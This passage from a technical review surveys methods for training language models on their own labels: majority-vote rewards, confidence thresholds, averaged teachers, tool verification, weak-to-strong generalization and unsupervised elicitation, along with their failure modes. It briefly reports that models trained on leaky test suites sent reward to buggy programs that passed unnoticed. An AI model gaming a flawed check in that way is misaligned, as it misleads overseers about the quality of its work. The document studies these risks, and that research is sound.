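| 0.10 | 3.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 1.73 | 0.43 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

The total push is greatest at f = 0.5, because a weak majority contributes fewer samples. Still, an answer with 10% of the vote gets 60% as much total push as one with 50%, and the same amount as one with 90%.

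Yan and colleagues' method gives a positive label only if the most common answer to a question has at least 37.5% of the samples and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Otherwise it abstains from giving any answer to that question a positive label. It also gives negative labels, which make an answer less likely. An answer gets one if it has less than 12.5% of the samples and the model was at least as uncertain as usual while writing the solutions that led to it, as measured by the average entropy of its next-token probabilities.

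Of the two pools of 100 questions described earlier, the rule helps with pool B but not with pool A. On 70 of pool B's questions, the model gives a wrong answer 50% of the time and the right one 40% of the time. With a very large vote, the rule would abstain on all 70 because the lead is only 10 points, and it would still accept the right answer on the other 30. With 64 samples, the wrong answer would pass the threshold by chance about four times in ten. On pool A's 40 bad questions, the wrong answer leads by 50% to 30%, which is enough for the rule to accept it. The rule would also accept $96 for the restaurant bill, which leads by 60% to 40%.

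In the experiments, the rule helped most where plain voting did badly. The accuracies below are percentages for votes over 32 samples. Minerva is a set of physics-based mathematics problems.

| Model and labelling rule | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, plain vote | 16.8 | 65.7 | 85.7 | 14.5 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, selective | 26.9 | 66.9 | 85.6 | 41.6 | 25.4 |
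| Qwen2.5-3B, plain vote | 2.6 | 39.4 | 66.9 | 31.6 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, selective | 8.4 | 41.5 | 68.2 | 29.5 | 25.7 |

The larger model gained 7.7 points on average, but more than two thirds of that came from Minerva, where plain voting peaked at 14.5% and then collapsed. The smaller model did worse on Minerva with the selective rule. Yan and colleagues think the rule abstained too often because the model's limited physics knowledge made its answers inconsistent, and because right answers written in different forms split the vote further.

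Negative labels seemed to matter more than abstaining. On the 2025 AIME, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 8.4% to 3.9% without the strict thresholds and to 1.2% without the negative labels. These differences amount to one or two problems out of 30, so the order is uncertain. On the AMC, removing the thresholds made almost no difference. Negative labels can also penalize right answers on hard questions. If only 2 of 32 samples are right and the model generated them with low confidence, the method makes them less likely.

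The August 2026 survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* concludes that several such safeguards reduce confirmation bias but leave the reward dependent on the model's own distribution of answers.

### Thresholds that vary by cluster

Using one confidence threshold for the whole pool assumes that equally confident labels are equally likely to be correct throughout it. Thapaliya, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Where LLM Annotators Fail*, tested this assumption on networks of documents, such as papers that cite each other. A language model labelled a few documents, and a second model learned from those labels and labelled the rest. In one data set, the language model correctly labelled 64.7% of the papers on databases. When the researchers grouped those papers by content, its accuracy was 81.0% in one cluster and 21.6% in another.

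Their method estimates how reliable a label is in each cluster by checking how often the language model gave the same label to neighbouring documents. With R as this estimate, the threshold for accepting a new pseudo-label is

τ + α(1 − R)

For example, if τ is 0.7 and α is 0.2, the threshold is 0.74 where R is 0.81 and 0.86 where R is 0.22, so a label in the bad cluster needs higher confidence to be accepted.

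The full method beat the strongest competing method in eight of ten comparisons, but the reliability estimates added only 0.49 points of accuracy on average, less than the typical variation between runs. Better estimates wouldn't have helped much, since estimates made from the true labels gave nearly the same results. The method also fails when the language model mislabels a whole cluster of neighbours in the same way, because their labels agree and R is high.

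### Slower teachers

In the loops described so far, a model that drifts soon trains on labels that reflect the drift. A teacher that changes more slowly weakens this feedback. A frozen checkpoint removes it, but its labels never improve. Averaged teachers and label caches are compromises between a frozen teacher and one that updates with the model. Most early studies of averaged teachers dealt with classification, such as labelling images. Speech researchers later tested both averaged teachers and label caches.

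Higuchi, Moritz and colleagues (2022), in *Momentum Pseudo-Labeling*, kept two copies of a recogniser. The student trained on hard labels from the teacher, and after each update the teacher's parameters φ moved slightly towards the student's parameters ξ:

φ ← αφ + (1 − α)ξ

With α = 0.999, the teacher's weights move 0.1% of the way toward the student's at each step, so they would take about 700 steps to cover half the distance if the student's weights didn't change. One bad batch therefore has little effect on the labels. The teacher also transcribed clean audio, while the student had to learn to produce the same transcript from a distorted version.

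A cache delays the labels instead of the parameters. Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *slimIPL*, stored batches of audio with their pseudo-labels and drew training batches from this store. Each time the system drew a batch, it had a 10% chance of replacing it in the store with a new batch and fresh labels. A stored batch was therefore used about ten times, and with 1,000 batches in the cache it stayed there for 10,000 updates on average. The word error rates on the harder validation set, in per cent, were:

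| Source of the labels | 10 hours transcribed | 100 hours transcribed |
|---|---|---|
| Current model, new labels at every update | Diverged | 7.5 |
| Cache | 14.0 | 7.5 |
| Averaged teacher | 15.0 | 7.9 |
| Averaged teacher and cache | 14.7 | 7.9 |

With little transcribed speech, the recogniser needed some delay to work, and without any it produced empty transcripts. With ten times as much transcribed speech, delay had no effect or did slight harm. Using both kinds of delay was no better than using a cache alone.

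Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, tried an averaged teacher on language models. For each question, the teacher sampled several solutions and took a vote, and the student earned a reward for matching the teacher's majority answer. The teacher followed the student quickly at first and more slowly later. These are the accuracies of Qwen3-8B-Base, in per cent, after training on a set of mathematics problems:

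| Source of the labels | MATH-500 | GSM8K | AMC | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4 | 27.8 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Vote of the current model | 79.8 | 89.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Vote of the averaged teacher | 80.8 | 92.4 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Gold answers | 82.6 | 87.3 | 54.2 | 17.2 |

The averaged teacher did a little better on three of the four tests. Zhang and colleagues say its main advantage is that training stays stable where other self-rewarding methods often collapse. They also had the model vote on a reworded version of each question and used the result to label the original. This gave similar accuracies and guards against answers that depend on the wording. It wouldn't help if the model made the same mistake with every wording, such as leaving out the appetiser.

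Other methods also use information from earlier in training. *ConsistRM* (2026) stores every label an item has received and uses their average along with the current label. *M-GRPO* (2025) combines a slowly updated model with self-rewarded training, and reports that simply drawing more samples made the collapse worse.

A slowly updated teacher delays the error but doesn't change which answer the model ends up with. In the three-sample example, a wrong answer that started at 60% probability passed 99% in six rounds. If the labels come from a teacher that moves only a tenth of the way to the student in each round, the teacher takes more than 60 rounds to reach the same point. The extra time helps only if the model is learning something from other questions that corrects this one, or if someone is checking a gold set.

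### Checking answers with a program

Wang and colleagues found that the votes on a question can't show whether the majority answer is wrong. Some answers, however, are easy to check by other means. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) had a second language model, the verifier, write a short Python program for each sampled solution. They instructed the verifier to recompute the answer from the problem and not to trust the solution. In the main setting, a solution counted as five votes instead of one if its answer matched the program's output.

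Suppose that, of 100 samples for the restaurant bill, 60 give the wrong answer, $96, and 40 give the right answer, $108. Suppose also that the check passes half of the right solutions and a fifth of the wrong ones, and that each solution that passes counts as five votes instead of one. The wrong answer then gets 108 votes (12 × 5 + 48) and the right answer gets 120 (20 × 5 + 20), so the right answer wins even though the check is poor. With these pass rates and vote weights, the right answer would win any two-way vote in which it has more than 37.5% of the samples.

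The assumed rates are close to those implied by the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier, which correctly judged 73% of solutions. Most of the solutions it passed were wrong, because the model produced many more wrong solutions than right ones. Liao and colleagues found that discarding all unverified solutions was less reliable than giving verified ones extra votes.

They also report that the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, and the largest gain was on the hardest test:

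| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 15.8% | 48.9% | 73.0% |
| With tool verification | 20.8% | 50.9% | 74.6% |
| Questions on which the check changed the label | 5.4% | 10.8% | 12.9% |

Within MATH-500, accuracy rose by 0.2 points on each of the two easiest levels and by 2.0 to 2.3 points on the other three. But the check changed the fewest labels on the AIME, where wrong majorities were most common, so most of those wrong majorities must have remained. The gain there is about one and a half problems out of 30. The result is more convincing because verification did better than plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test.

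The clearest case came from logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The starting model solved 52.1% of them. Training on plain votes lowered this to 48.6%, while training with a logic solver as the check raised it to 78.5%.

With verification, 16 samples gave 20.0% on the AIME, compared with 15.8% for 64 samples without it, and used 60% fewer tokens. But the verifier has to be able to write working code. A verifier with half a billion parameters often just printed the answer it was supposed to check, and average accuracy was 14.3%, compared with 15.7% for plain voting.

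A program catches mistakes in calculation more reliably than mistakes in reading the problem. If the verifier also leaves out the appetiser, its code will run without an error and return $96, and the wrong answer will get the extra votes. The risk is greatest when a model verifies itself. Self-verification still beat plain voting on all three models tested, but by less than a separate verifier did.

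### Verifiers trained on a few gold labels

Many tasks have no program that can check the answer. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (Kato, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier trained instead, using only 200 mathematics problems with gold answers. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, wrote a solution to each problem, which the researchers marked right or wrong using the gold answer. They then trained a second copy to tell the right solutions from the wrong ones. The first copy wrote solutions to 100,000 problems without gold answers, and the researchers kept the 2,911 that the verifier accepted with the most confidence.

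| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 25.2% |
| 200 gold-labelled problems | 26.6% |
| The same 200, plus all 100,000 pseudo-labels | 25.6% |
| The same 200, plus 34,731 accepted by the verifier | 27.4% |
| The same 200, plus the 2,911 accepted most confidently | 30.1% |
| 3,000 gold-labelled problems | 30.6% |

Plain self-training on all the pseudo-labels brought almost no improvement, while self-training with the strictest filter did nearly as well as training on 15 times as many gold labels. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because the method also used 500 gold-labelled problems to decide when to stop training. The test set also had 500 problems, so each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points. A second experiment, in which a larger model wrote programs to answer questions about images, showed a similar pattern with smaller differences.

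Ranking solutions by the verifier's confidence hardly improved the accuracy of the selected ones when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the verdict. Measuring it by entropy did improve accuracy, especially in the top 10%. The two measures would give the same order if entropy were computed over only the two possible verdicts. But it was computed over the verifier's whole vocabulary, so the useful signal must have come from the probability the verifier gave to other tokens.

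### How good a check has to be

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, give a condition under which an imperfect check is good enough. Let p be the share of wrong pseudo-labels, φ the chance that the check keeps a right one, and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. After filtering, right labels outnumber wrong ones if (1 − p)φ > pψ, which is the same as

p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

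For a simple classifier with two classes and unlimited data, they prove that accuracy is 100% when the share of wrong labels before filtering is below this limit and 0% when it is above. Without a filter, φ and ψ are both 1 and the limit is 50%. A filter that keeps half of the right labels and a fifth of the wrong ones raises the limit to 71%.

Their experiments suggest that a model's candidate answers often include a right one, even when the model can't pick it out. They trained a small network to compute the eigenvalues of matrices. Its greedy answer was within 1% of the truth for 20.2% of matrices. Among 50 candidate answers, at least one was that close for 60.4% of matrices, but the candidate the network rated most probable was that close for only 19.2%. A second experiment suggests that a stronger model is not always a better judge. When they filtered news summaries written by Llama-2,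 using Llama-3 as the filter gave worse results than using Llama-2 itself.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives a more lenient condition for reinforcement learning with two outcomes. Wrong answers die out if φ is greater than ψ and take over if it is smaller. A repeated filter behaves the same way if each new model produces right and wrong answers in the proportions that passed the last check, because each round then multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by ψ/φ. With the rates above, an error rate of 90% would fall to 78%, 59% and then 37% over three rounds. Training only on the most common label after the first round would instead have locked in the wrong answer.

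A majority vote meets this condition only on questions where the majority is right, because there it rewards every right answer and no wrong one. When the majority is wrong, the vote rewards some wrong answers and no right ones (ψ > 0 and φ = 0), so training on it makes the model worse on the questions that need correcting.

An outside check can have the same weakness on a smaller scale. Feng and colleagues assume that the check treats each item independently and that its error rates don't depend on the kind of item. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied models that learned to program from test suites with gaps. On average, programs that wrongly passed did not become more common in any of the three model families. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the gaps went to programs with real bugs, concentrated on certain tasks. The condition therefore has to hold for each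 kind of question. If a verifier is good on average but accepts every $96 bill, the model will still learn to leave out the appetiser.

### Mixing in gold labels

Gold labels can also go directly into training. *DE-Venus* (2026) supports this for reinforcement learning, basing the reward on gold answers where they exist and on votes elsewhere. *TraPO* (2025) uses the gold-labelled questions to guide learning on the rest, and reports that with 10% of the gold labels, its results are close to full supervision.

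How much weight the gold labels need depends on the errors they have to correct. Suppose the training set has 200 gold labels and 10,000 pseudo-labels, 5% of the questions in each set are about restaurant bills, and all the pseudo-labels on bills are wrong. If every example counts equally, there are 10 correct labels on bills and 500 wrong ones, so each gold label would need 50 times the weight of a pseudo-label to balance them. The standard loss described at the start avoids this by averaging over each set separately and multiplying the pseudo-label average by γ. With γ below 1, the correct labels on bills have more total weight than the wrong ones.

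Giving the gold labels more weight may not be enough, because a large network can memorise ten bills and still make the same mistake on the others. Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues tested several ratios of pseudo-label updates to gold-label updates in speech recognition. With 10 hours of transcribed speech and 960 hours of untranscribed speech, a ratio of 10:1 worked best, which meant the model trained on each transcribed hour about ten times as often as on each untranscribed one. The exact ratio mattered little, with error rates between 14.0% and 15.0% for ratios from 1:1 to 20:1.

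The quality of the first labels mattered far more. A recogniser that began self-training after 5,000 updates on transcribed speech, when its word error rate was 91%, ended at 56.8%. One that began after 20,000 updates, when its error rate was 60%, ended at 14.0%. It is therefore worth making full use of the gold labels before adding any pseudo-labels.

The number of gold labels needed depends on the rarest kind of mistake that matters. A kind of question that makes up 1% of the pool has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100, and a 5% chance of being absent from a sample of 300. These gold labels are in addition to the ones set aside for testing.

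Adding only a few gold labels can even make the results worse. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) fitted a statistical model to repeated yes-or-no judgements by language models and measured how well it ranked true items above false ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). When the judgements were barely informative, the score was 0.650 without gold labels, fell to 0.517 with gold labels for 5% of the items, and returned to 0.648 only with gold labels for half of them. With so few gold labels, the fitted model sometimes reversed the true and false items, because it was no longer fitted under the assumption that the judgements were better than chance.

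*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) looks at which questions people should label when they can label only a few. Some of the labels should go to a random sample of the model's confident answers. Labeling only the questions with the most divided votes would settle the close cases but miss the questions on which the model is confidently wrong.

### Failures, remedies and remaining risks

| Failure | Remedy | Remaining risk |
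|---|---|---|
| Doubtful labels enter training | Confidence threshold | Confident errors pass, and more of them pass as confidence rises |
| A scattered vote produces a label by chance | Abstain unless the lead is clear | Clear but wrong majorities pass, and split votes leave some questions without labels |
| Labels are worse in some parts of the pool | Thresholds that vary by cluster | Neighbours that share an error look reliable |
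| Hard labels inflate confidence | Softer labels | The favoured answer still wins, right or wrong |
| The labels follow a drifting model | Averaged teacher, cache or frozen checkpoint | A wrong answer that leads at the start stays in the labels |
| One answer spreads to unrelated questions | Outcome masking | Bad reasoning still earns a reward if most samples share it |
| Most samples share a wrong calculation | Tool verification | The verifier may misread the question in the same way, or copy the answer |
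| No program can check the answer | Verifier trained on gold labels | It may be wrong about a whole kind of question |
| The model always gets one kind of question wrong | Gold labels in training | Rare kinds may be missing from the gold set, or the model may memorise the few examples |

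## Use where people cannot supply reliable labels

Most of these remedies depend on a person or a program that can tell right answers from wrong ones, at least on a few items. For some tasks there may be neither. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, too much for any reviewer to judge reliably as safe or dangerous to run. If people label such work anyway, the model may learn their mistakes. Self-labelling is attractive here because people don't have to judge each item. A model trained on a vast amount of text may already be able to tell good code from bad. If so, training only has to bring that ability out, a process researchers call elicitation.

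The stopping rule, the calibration check and the trained verifier all need gold labels, so these safeguards are also unavailable here. Without them, a run that has settled on wrong labels looks just like a successful one. Researchers therefore test these methods on tasks that have gold answers, but use the answers only to score the result.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns and his co-authors, who worked at OpenAI, used a small language model in place of the human supervisor. The experiment had four steps:

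1. Fine-tune a small model, the supervisor, on gold labels for half of a data set.
2. Let the supervisor label the other half.
3. Fine-tune a larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
4. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on gold labels, to find the highest accuracy one could expect from the student.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

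gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered a third of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. The student is refit only once, on another model's pseudo-labels, so this is not a full self-training loop.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computation in pretraining as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of it with the smallest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. On reward modelling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, students usually recovered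 only about 10%.

Plain fine-tuning trains the student to reproduce all the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added a confidence loss, which mixes the student's own hard label (1 for "true", 0 for "false") into the target:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability of "true" + α × student's hard label

For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own label, rose from 0 to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. If the supervisor gives "true" a probability of 0.9 and the student's label is "false", then at α = 0.75 the target probability of "true" is 0.25 × 0.9, or 0.225, so training pushes the student towards "false". Once α passes 0.5, about 13% of the way through training, the student's label outweighs even a certain supervisor. The method is then close to hard EM, with the supervisor's labels as a starting point. The method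 also forced half the student's labels in each batch to be "true", which prevents a collapse onto one label but requires some idea of how common each label is.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It made smaller students slightly worse, and it helped little or did harm on some data sets where the student and supervisor were close in size or where larger models did worse even with gold labels.

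*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) found only a slight gain from the same loss with GPT-2 series models. These students were much weaker, and α was only 0.2. At that setting, the supervisor's label still outweighs the student's if the supervisor gives it a probability above 62.5%.

### When the student copies the supervisor's errors

Comparing the two models' answers shows how much the student copies the supervisor. If the supervisor is right on 70% of items and the student agrees with it on 85%, the student must repeat the supervisor's wrong answer on at least 15% of all items, which is half of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found that with plain fine-tuning, agreement was consistently high, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

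When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at peak accuracy would have raised recovery by 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but finding that peak requires gold labels. Stopping when the student best matched held-out labels from the supervisor raised recovery by only about 5 points.

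The type of error mattered as much as the number. In one test, the supervisor used a subset of the student's features, so the student could reproduce its errors exactly, and the student was barely more accurate than the supervisor. When the researchers replaced these shared errors with the same number of independent, random ones, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a more extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's label into the prompt, as in "I think this is correct. What do you think?" Average recovery fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain fine-tuning, and from around 80% to 4.6% with the confidence loss.

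Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not hold for human supervisors. The students had no particular training in imitating small language models, whereas a model trained on human writing gets a lot of practice at predicting what people say. Human errors could therefore be much easier to copy.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a condition under which a student corrects its teacher. Like the theorem of Wei and colleagues, it relies on wrongly labelled items having correctly labelled neighbours, but the student only has to give most items the same label as most of their neighbours. Within one class, let e be the teacher's error rate and d the share of items on which the student disagrees with the teacher. The constant c measures how closely the right labels are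 connected to the wrong ones. If the student is correct on a share u of the rightly labelled items, the neighbours of those items must make up at least a share cu of the wrongly labelled ones. For a student that never changes its answer between neighbours, the bound is

student's error ≤ d + e(1 − 1.5c)

They tested this on film reviews, with paraphrases as neighbours. The teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", and negative if it occurred less often. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained model's sentence representations.

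| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error | 11% | 33% |
| Measured c | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Upper bound on student's error (tighter version) | 5% | 37% |
| Student's actual error, worst of five runs | 4% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's errors on negative reviews and did slightly worse than the teacher on positive ones. The bound guaranteed only in advance that the student would improve on the teacher for negative reviews, and gave no such guarantee for positive ones. Lang and colleagues had to know which of the teacher's labels were wrong to measure c, so nobody could measure it this way on a task without gold labels.

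*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this result and attributes the correction to items with two kinds of clue, one that the weak model can use and a harder one that only the strong model can use. For example, a review might contain both the word "incredible" and subtler praise. The strong model can learn from such reviews to recognise the subtler praise even when it appears without an obvious word like "incredible".

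### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do without a supervisor altogether. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with a pretrained model that has had no further training and a set of claims to mark true or false, such as "this solution is correct" or "response A is more helpful than response B". It looks for a set of labels D with a high score:

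U(D) = α × Σ log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled items) − number of contradictions

The sum is the "mutual predictability" of the labels. To compute each term, one puts the other labelled items in the prompt as examples and reads off the probability the model gives y_i. The constant α, usually between 20 and 50, weights the sum. Contradictions are pairs of labels that can't both hold, such as two different answers to one maths problem both marked true. The score needs the contradiction term because marking every claim "true" would also make each label easy to predict.

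Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, and the same two claims about hacking unit tests and writing correct code. The ban on contradictions leaves four possible labellings. Two follow no single rule, because one favours honesty and hacking and the other favours lying and correct code. The intended labelling favours honesty and correct code. The fourth favours lying and hacking, and it is also consistent because it always picks the more harmful option. Only the model's understanding of the word "harmless" favours the intended labelling over the fourth.

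Trying every labelling would take far too long, so ICM uses a random search:

1. Pick a few items, usually eight, label them at random and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another item, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that is most probable given all the others.
3. If this causes a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives for the items involved and keep the one with the best score.
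4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by Δ, keep it anyway with probability e^(−Δ/T).
5. Lower T slightly and return to step 2.

T starts at 10, when the search has a 61% chance of accepting a change that lowers the score by 5. After 1,000 steps, the chance is about 2%. Accepting some bad changes early lets the search leave a poor set of labels before it settles.

Hard EM and ICM both look for a single labelling with high joint probability under the model. In hard EM, labels affect each other only through the refit, so a wrong label has already influenced the weights before the item is relabelled. ICM puts the labels in the prompt, where they can affect each other and be revised before any training. When Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong on one task, ICM's accuracy dropped only moderately. But starting with a label for every item, as hard EM does,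 often trapped the search in a poor solution.

After the search, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the labels. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same models on gold or human labels, and on labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model with extensive training on human feedback. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Task | Gold or human labels | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 78.1 (gold) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
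| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA) | 92.0 (gold) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which reply is better? (Alpaca) | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 (gold) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

ICM nearly matched the gold labels on three tasks and beat human labels on the fourth, Alpaca. Part of that lead may come from noise in the human labels, since one person labelled each training item while the test labels were majority votes of four people.

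Wen and colleagues found that labels with random errors gave worse results than ICM's labels, even though the two sets were equally accurate. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that random errors do less harm than systematic ones. One possible reason is that Wen and colleagues used the labels as examples in a prompt, without refitting the model. Another is that ICM's errors probably fall on items that the model would have got wrong anyway, so they do little to lower its accuracy further.

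They also built a task on which ICM was bound to fail. The "better" poem in each pair was the one that mentioned the sun, but the prompt asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. They attribute this to the concept not being salient to the model, meaning that the model does not associate mentions of the sun with a better poem. No method could have guessed this preference without labels. But a user with such a preference and no gold set would still have received a complete set of labels with few contradictions.

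### How much the search adds

*Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, 2026) compared ICM's published results with those of simpler methods on the same data. Showing the model a few examples with random labels closed 53 to 93% of the gap between its accuracy with no examples and its accuracy with many gold-labelled ones. Much of the improvement therefore comes from showing the model what the task looks like.

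They then had the model label some items, used those labels as examples for labelling more, and removed contradictions after each pass. This recovered 83 to 100% of the gap. In a fine-tuning version, the model labelled 512 items, trained on them, and labelled the next 512 with its new weights. This is essentially hard EM in small batches with a ban on contradictions, and it recovered 91 to 99% of the gap between the untrained model and one fine-tuned on gold labels. On these tasks, ICM's elaborate search has little advantage over a simple loop. The ban on contradictions, which adds a little outside knowledge about the task, matters more.

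These results came from about 2,000 training items. With about 30,000, gold labels raised accuracy by roughly another 10 points, while the self-labelling methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed to between 50 and 55% within one or two passes through the data. Labelling the pool once and keeping those labels fixed prevented the collapse, but the better labelling methods still gained nothing from the larger pool. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a long training run on gold labels teaches the model something new, which elicitation can't do. They did not test ICM itself at this size because it needed too much compute. Each step runs the model on every labelled item, so the total compute grows with the square of the number of items.

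They also had trouble reproducing ICM. With the official code and the settings its authors confirmed, label accuracy on Alpaca rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 items. Without gold labels, they would have had no reason to stop at 75%.

### Self-labelled reward models

Reward modelling is the most practical use so far. Companies train a reward model on pairs of replies in which the better one is labelled, then use reinforcement learning to train an assistant to write replies that score well. Wen and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs by judging the claim "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B".

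Prompts with thousands of long conversations don't fit into a model's context window, so the researchers used a version of ICM that is much closer to hard EM. The model first labeled every pair. The researchers then split the pairs into parts. For each part, they fine-tuned a model on the labels of all the other parts and used it to relabel that part. They trained on the new labels and repeated the process.

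In ordinary hard EM, a model that has memorised its own labels repeats them when it relabels the data. This method avoids that by relabelling each part of the pool with a model that has not trained on that part's current labels. As printed, however, the algorithm starts each later round from weights already trained on the whole pool, which weakens the protection. Errors shared across the parts survive anyway, because the model learns them from the other parts. The method also resolves contradictions in favour of the most confident label, so a confident error can overturn a correct label on a related item.

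On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, self-labelled data did best where human labels were scarce. Training on 5,000 self-labelled pairs beat training on 512 human-labelled pairs by 15.2% with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, and by 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Training on 5,000 human-labelled pairs was slightly worse than training on self-labelled data for Haiku, but better on average for Sonnet. On two of the hardest parts of the test, most reward models were close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%.

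They also trained two assistants, one with each kind of reward model, for 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic used in production, scored their replies. The two assistants did equally well on average, but the one with the self-labelled reward model did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were better in maths and code.

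A preference label records which answer people judge to be better. If self-labelling produces the answer a typical person would give, it will do well on chat, where that answer is close to the target, but it may do badly on code, where an answer can please people and still be wrong. The results fit this pattern, though label quality could also explain them.

### From coherence to truth

In outline, the argument for trusting a self-labelled data set has two plausible premises. A coherent labelling, whose labels support one another, is probable under the model, and the true labelling is coherent. To conclude that the search finds the true labelling, the argument also needs the premise that no false labelling is as coherent as the true one.

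*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), an earlier paper led by Burns, relies on a similar premise, that truth obeys certain rules of consistency and little else represented inside a language model is likely to do so. Its method, contrast-consistent search, trains a small classifier on the model's internal activations for each question, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". Training pushes the classifier's two probabilities to add up to one and away from an even split.

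Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that these conditions don't single out the truth. For any property that some questions have and others lack, such as an even number of letters, a classifier can give "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 on questions that have the property, and do the reverse on the others. Its two probabilities always add up to one and it is never uncertain, so it meets the training objective perfectly.

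They also tested whether training favours the truth in practice. They added a sentence to each film review giving a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice. The trained classifiers predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict whether the review was positive.

Mutual predictability, which Wen and colleagues say addresses this problem, rules out labels with no pattern that the model can recognise. But the labels could still follow a pattern other than the truth that the model recognises just as easily, such as what a typical person would say. Suppose most people forget the appetiser when they work out a restaurant bill. A labelling could then mark the answer without the appetiser as true on every bill and the correct answer as false. Every label would be wrong, but each would be easy to predict from the others, and none would contradict another because only one answer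 per bill is marked true.

With many items, a small difference in predictability can determine which of the two labellings is more probable. Suppose the true rule starts out nine times as probable as the popular one. Given enough examples, the model predicts each label with probability 0.98 under the true rule and 0.99 under the popular one. Over 1,000 items, this multiplies the odds in favour of the popular labelling by (0.99/0.98)^1000, or about 26,000, so the popular labelling ends up nearly 3,000 times as probable as the true one. ICM's score leaves out even the true rule's initial advantage, because the model predicts every label from all the others.

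Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give the most developed defence. They define coherence as the joint probability of all the answers, with each one predicted from those before it, and show that ICM and simple relabelling loops are closely related to maximising it. A coherent set of answers is one that the model can describe in few bits, and preferring short descriptions is a standard way to avoid overfitting. In their theory, one maximises accuracy on N gold-labelled items minus a penalty:

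penalty = √[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

L is the description length in bits and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. For L = 100 and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 32 percentage points with 1,000 gold labels and 10 points with 10,000. The paper proves that the best worst-case guarantee comes from measuring L with the model closest to the process that generates the answers, and argues that a pretrained model is the best one available for this.

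This theory explains why coherence helps when there are some gold labels. Without any, the penalty has no limit, so the theorem guarantees nothing, and Qiu and colleagues only conjecture about when the search still reaches the same result. "Accuracy" in the theorem also means agreement with the process that generates the answers. If a pretrained model is close to that process because people wrote both the training text and the answers, the theorem supports predicting what people would write. Those predictions are true only where people would write the truth, and nobody knows whether they would on questions they can't answer.

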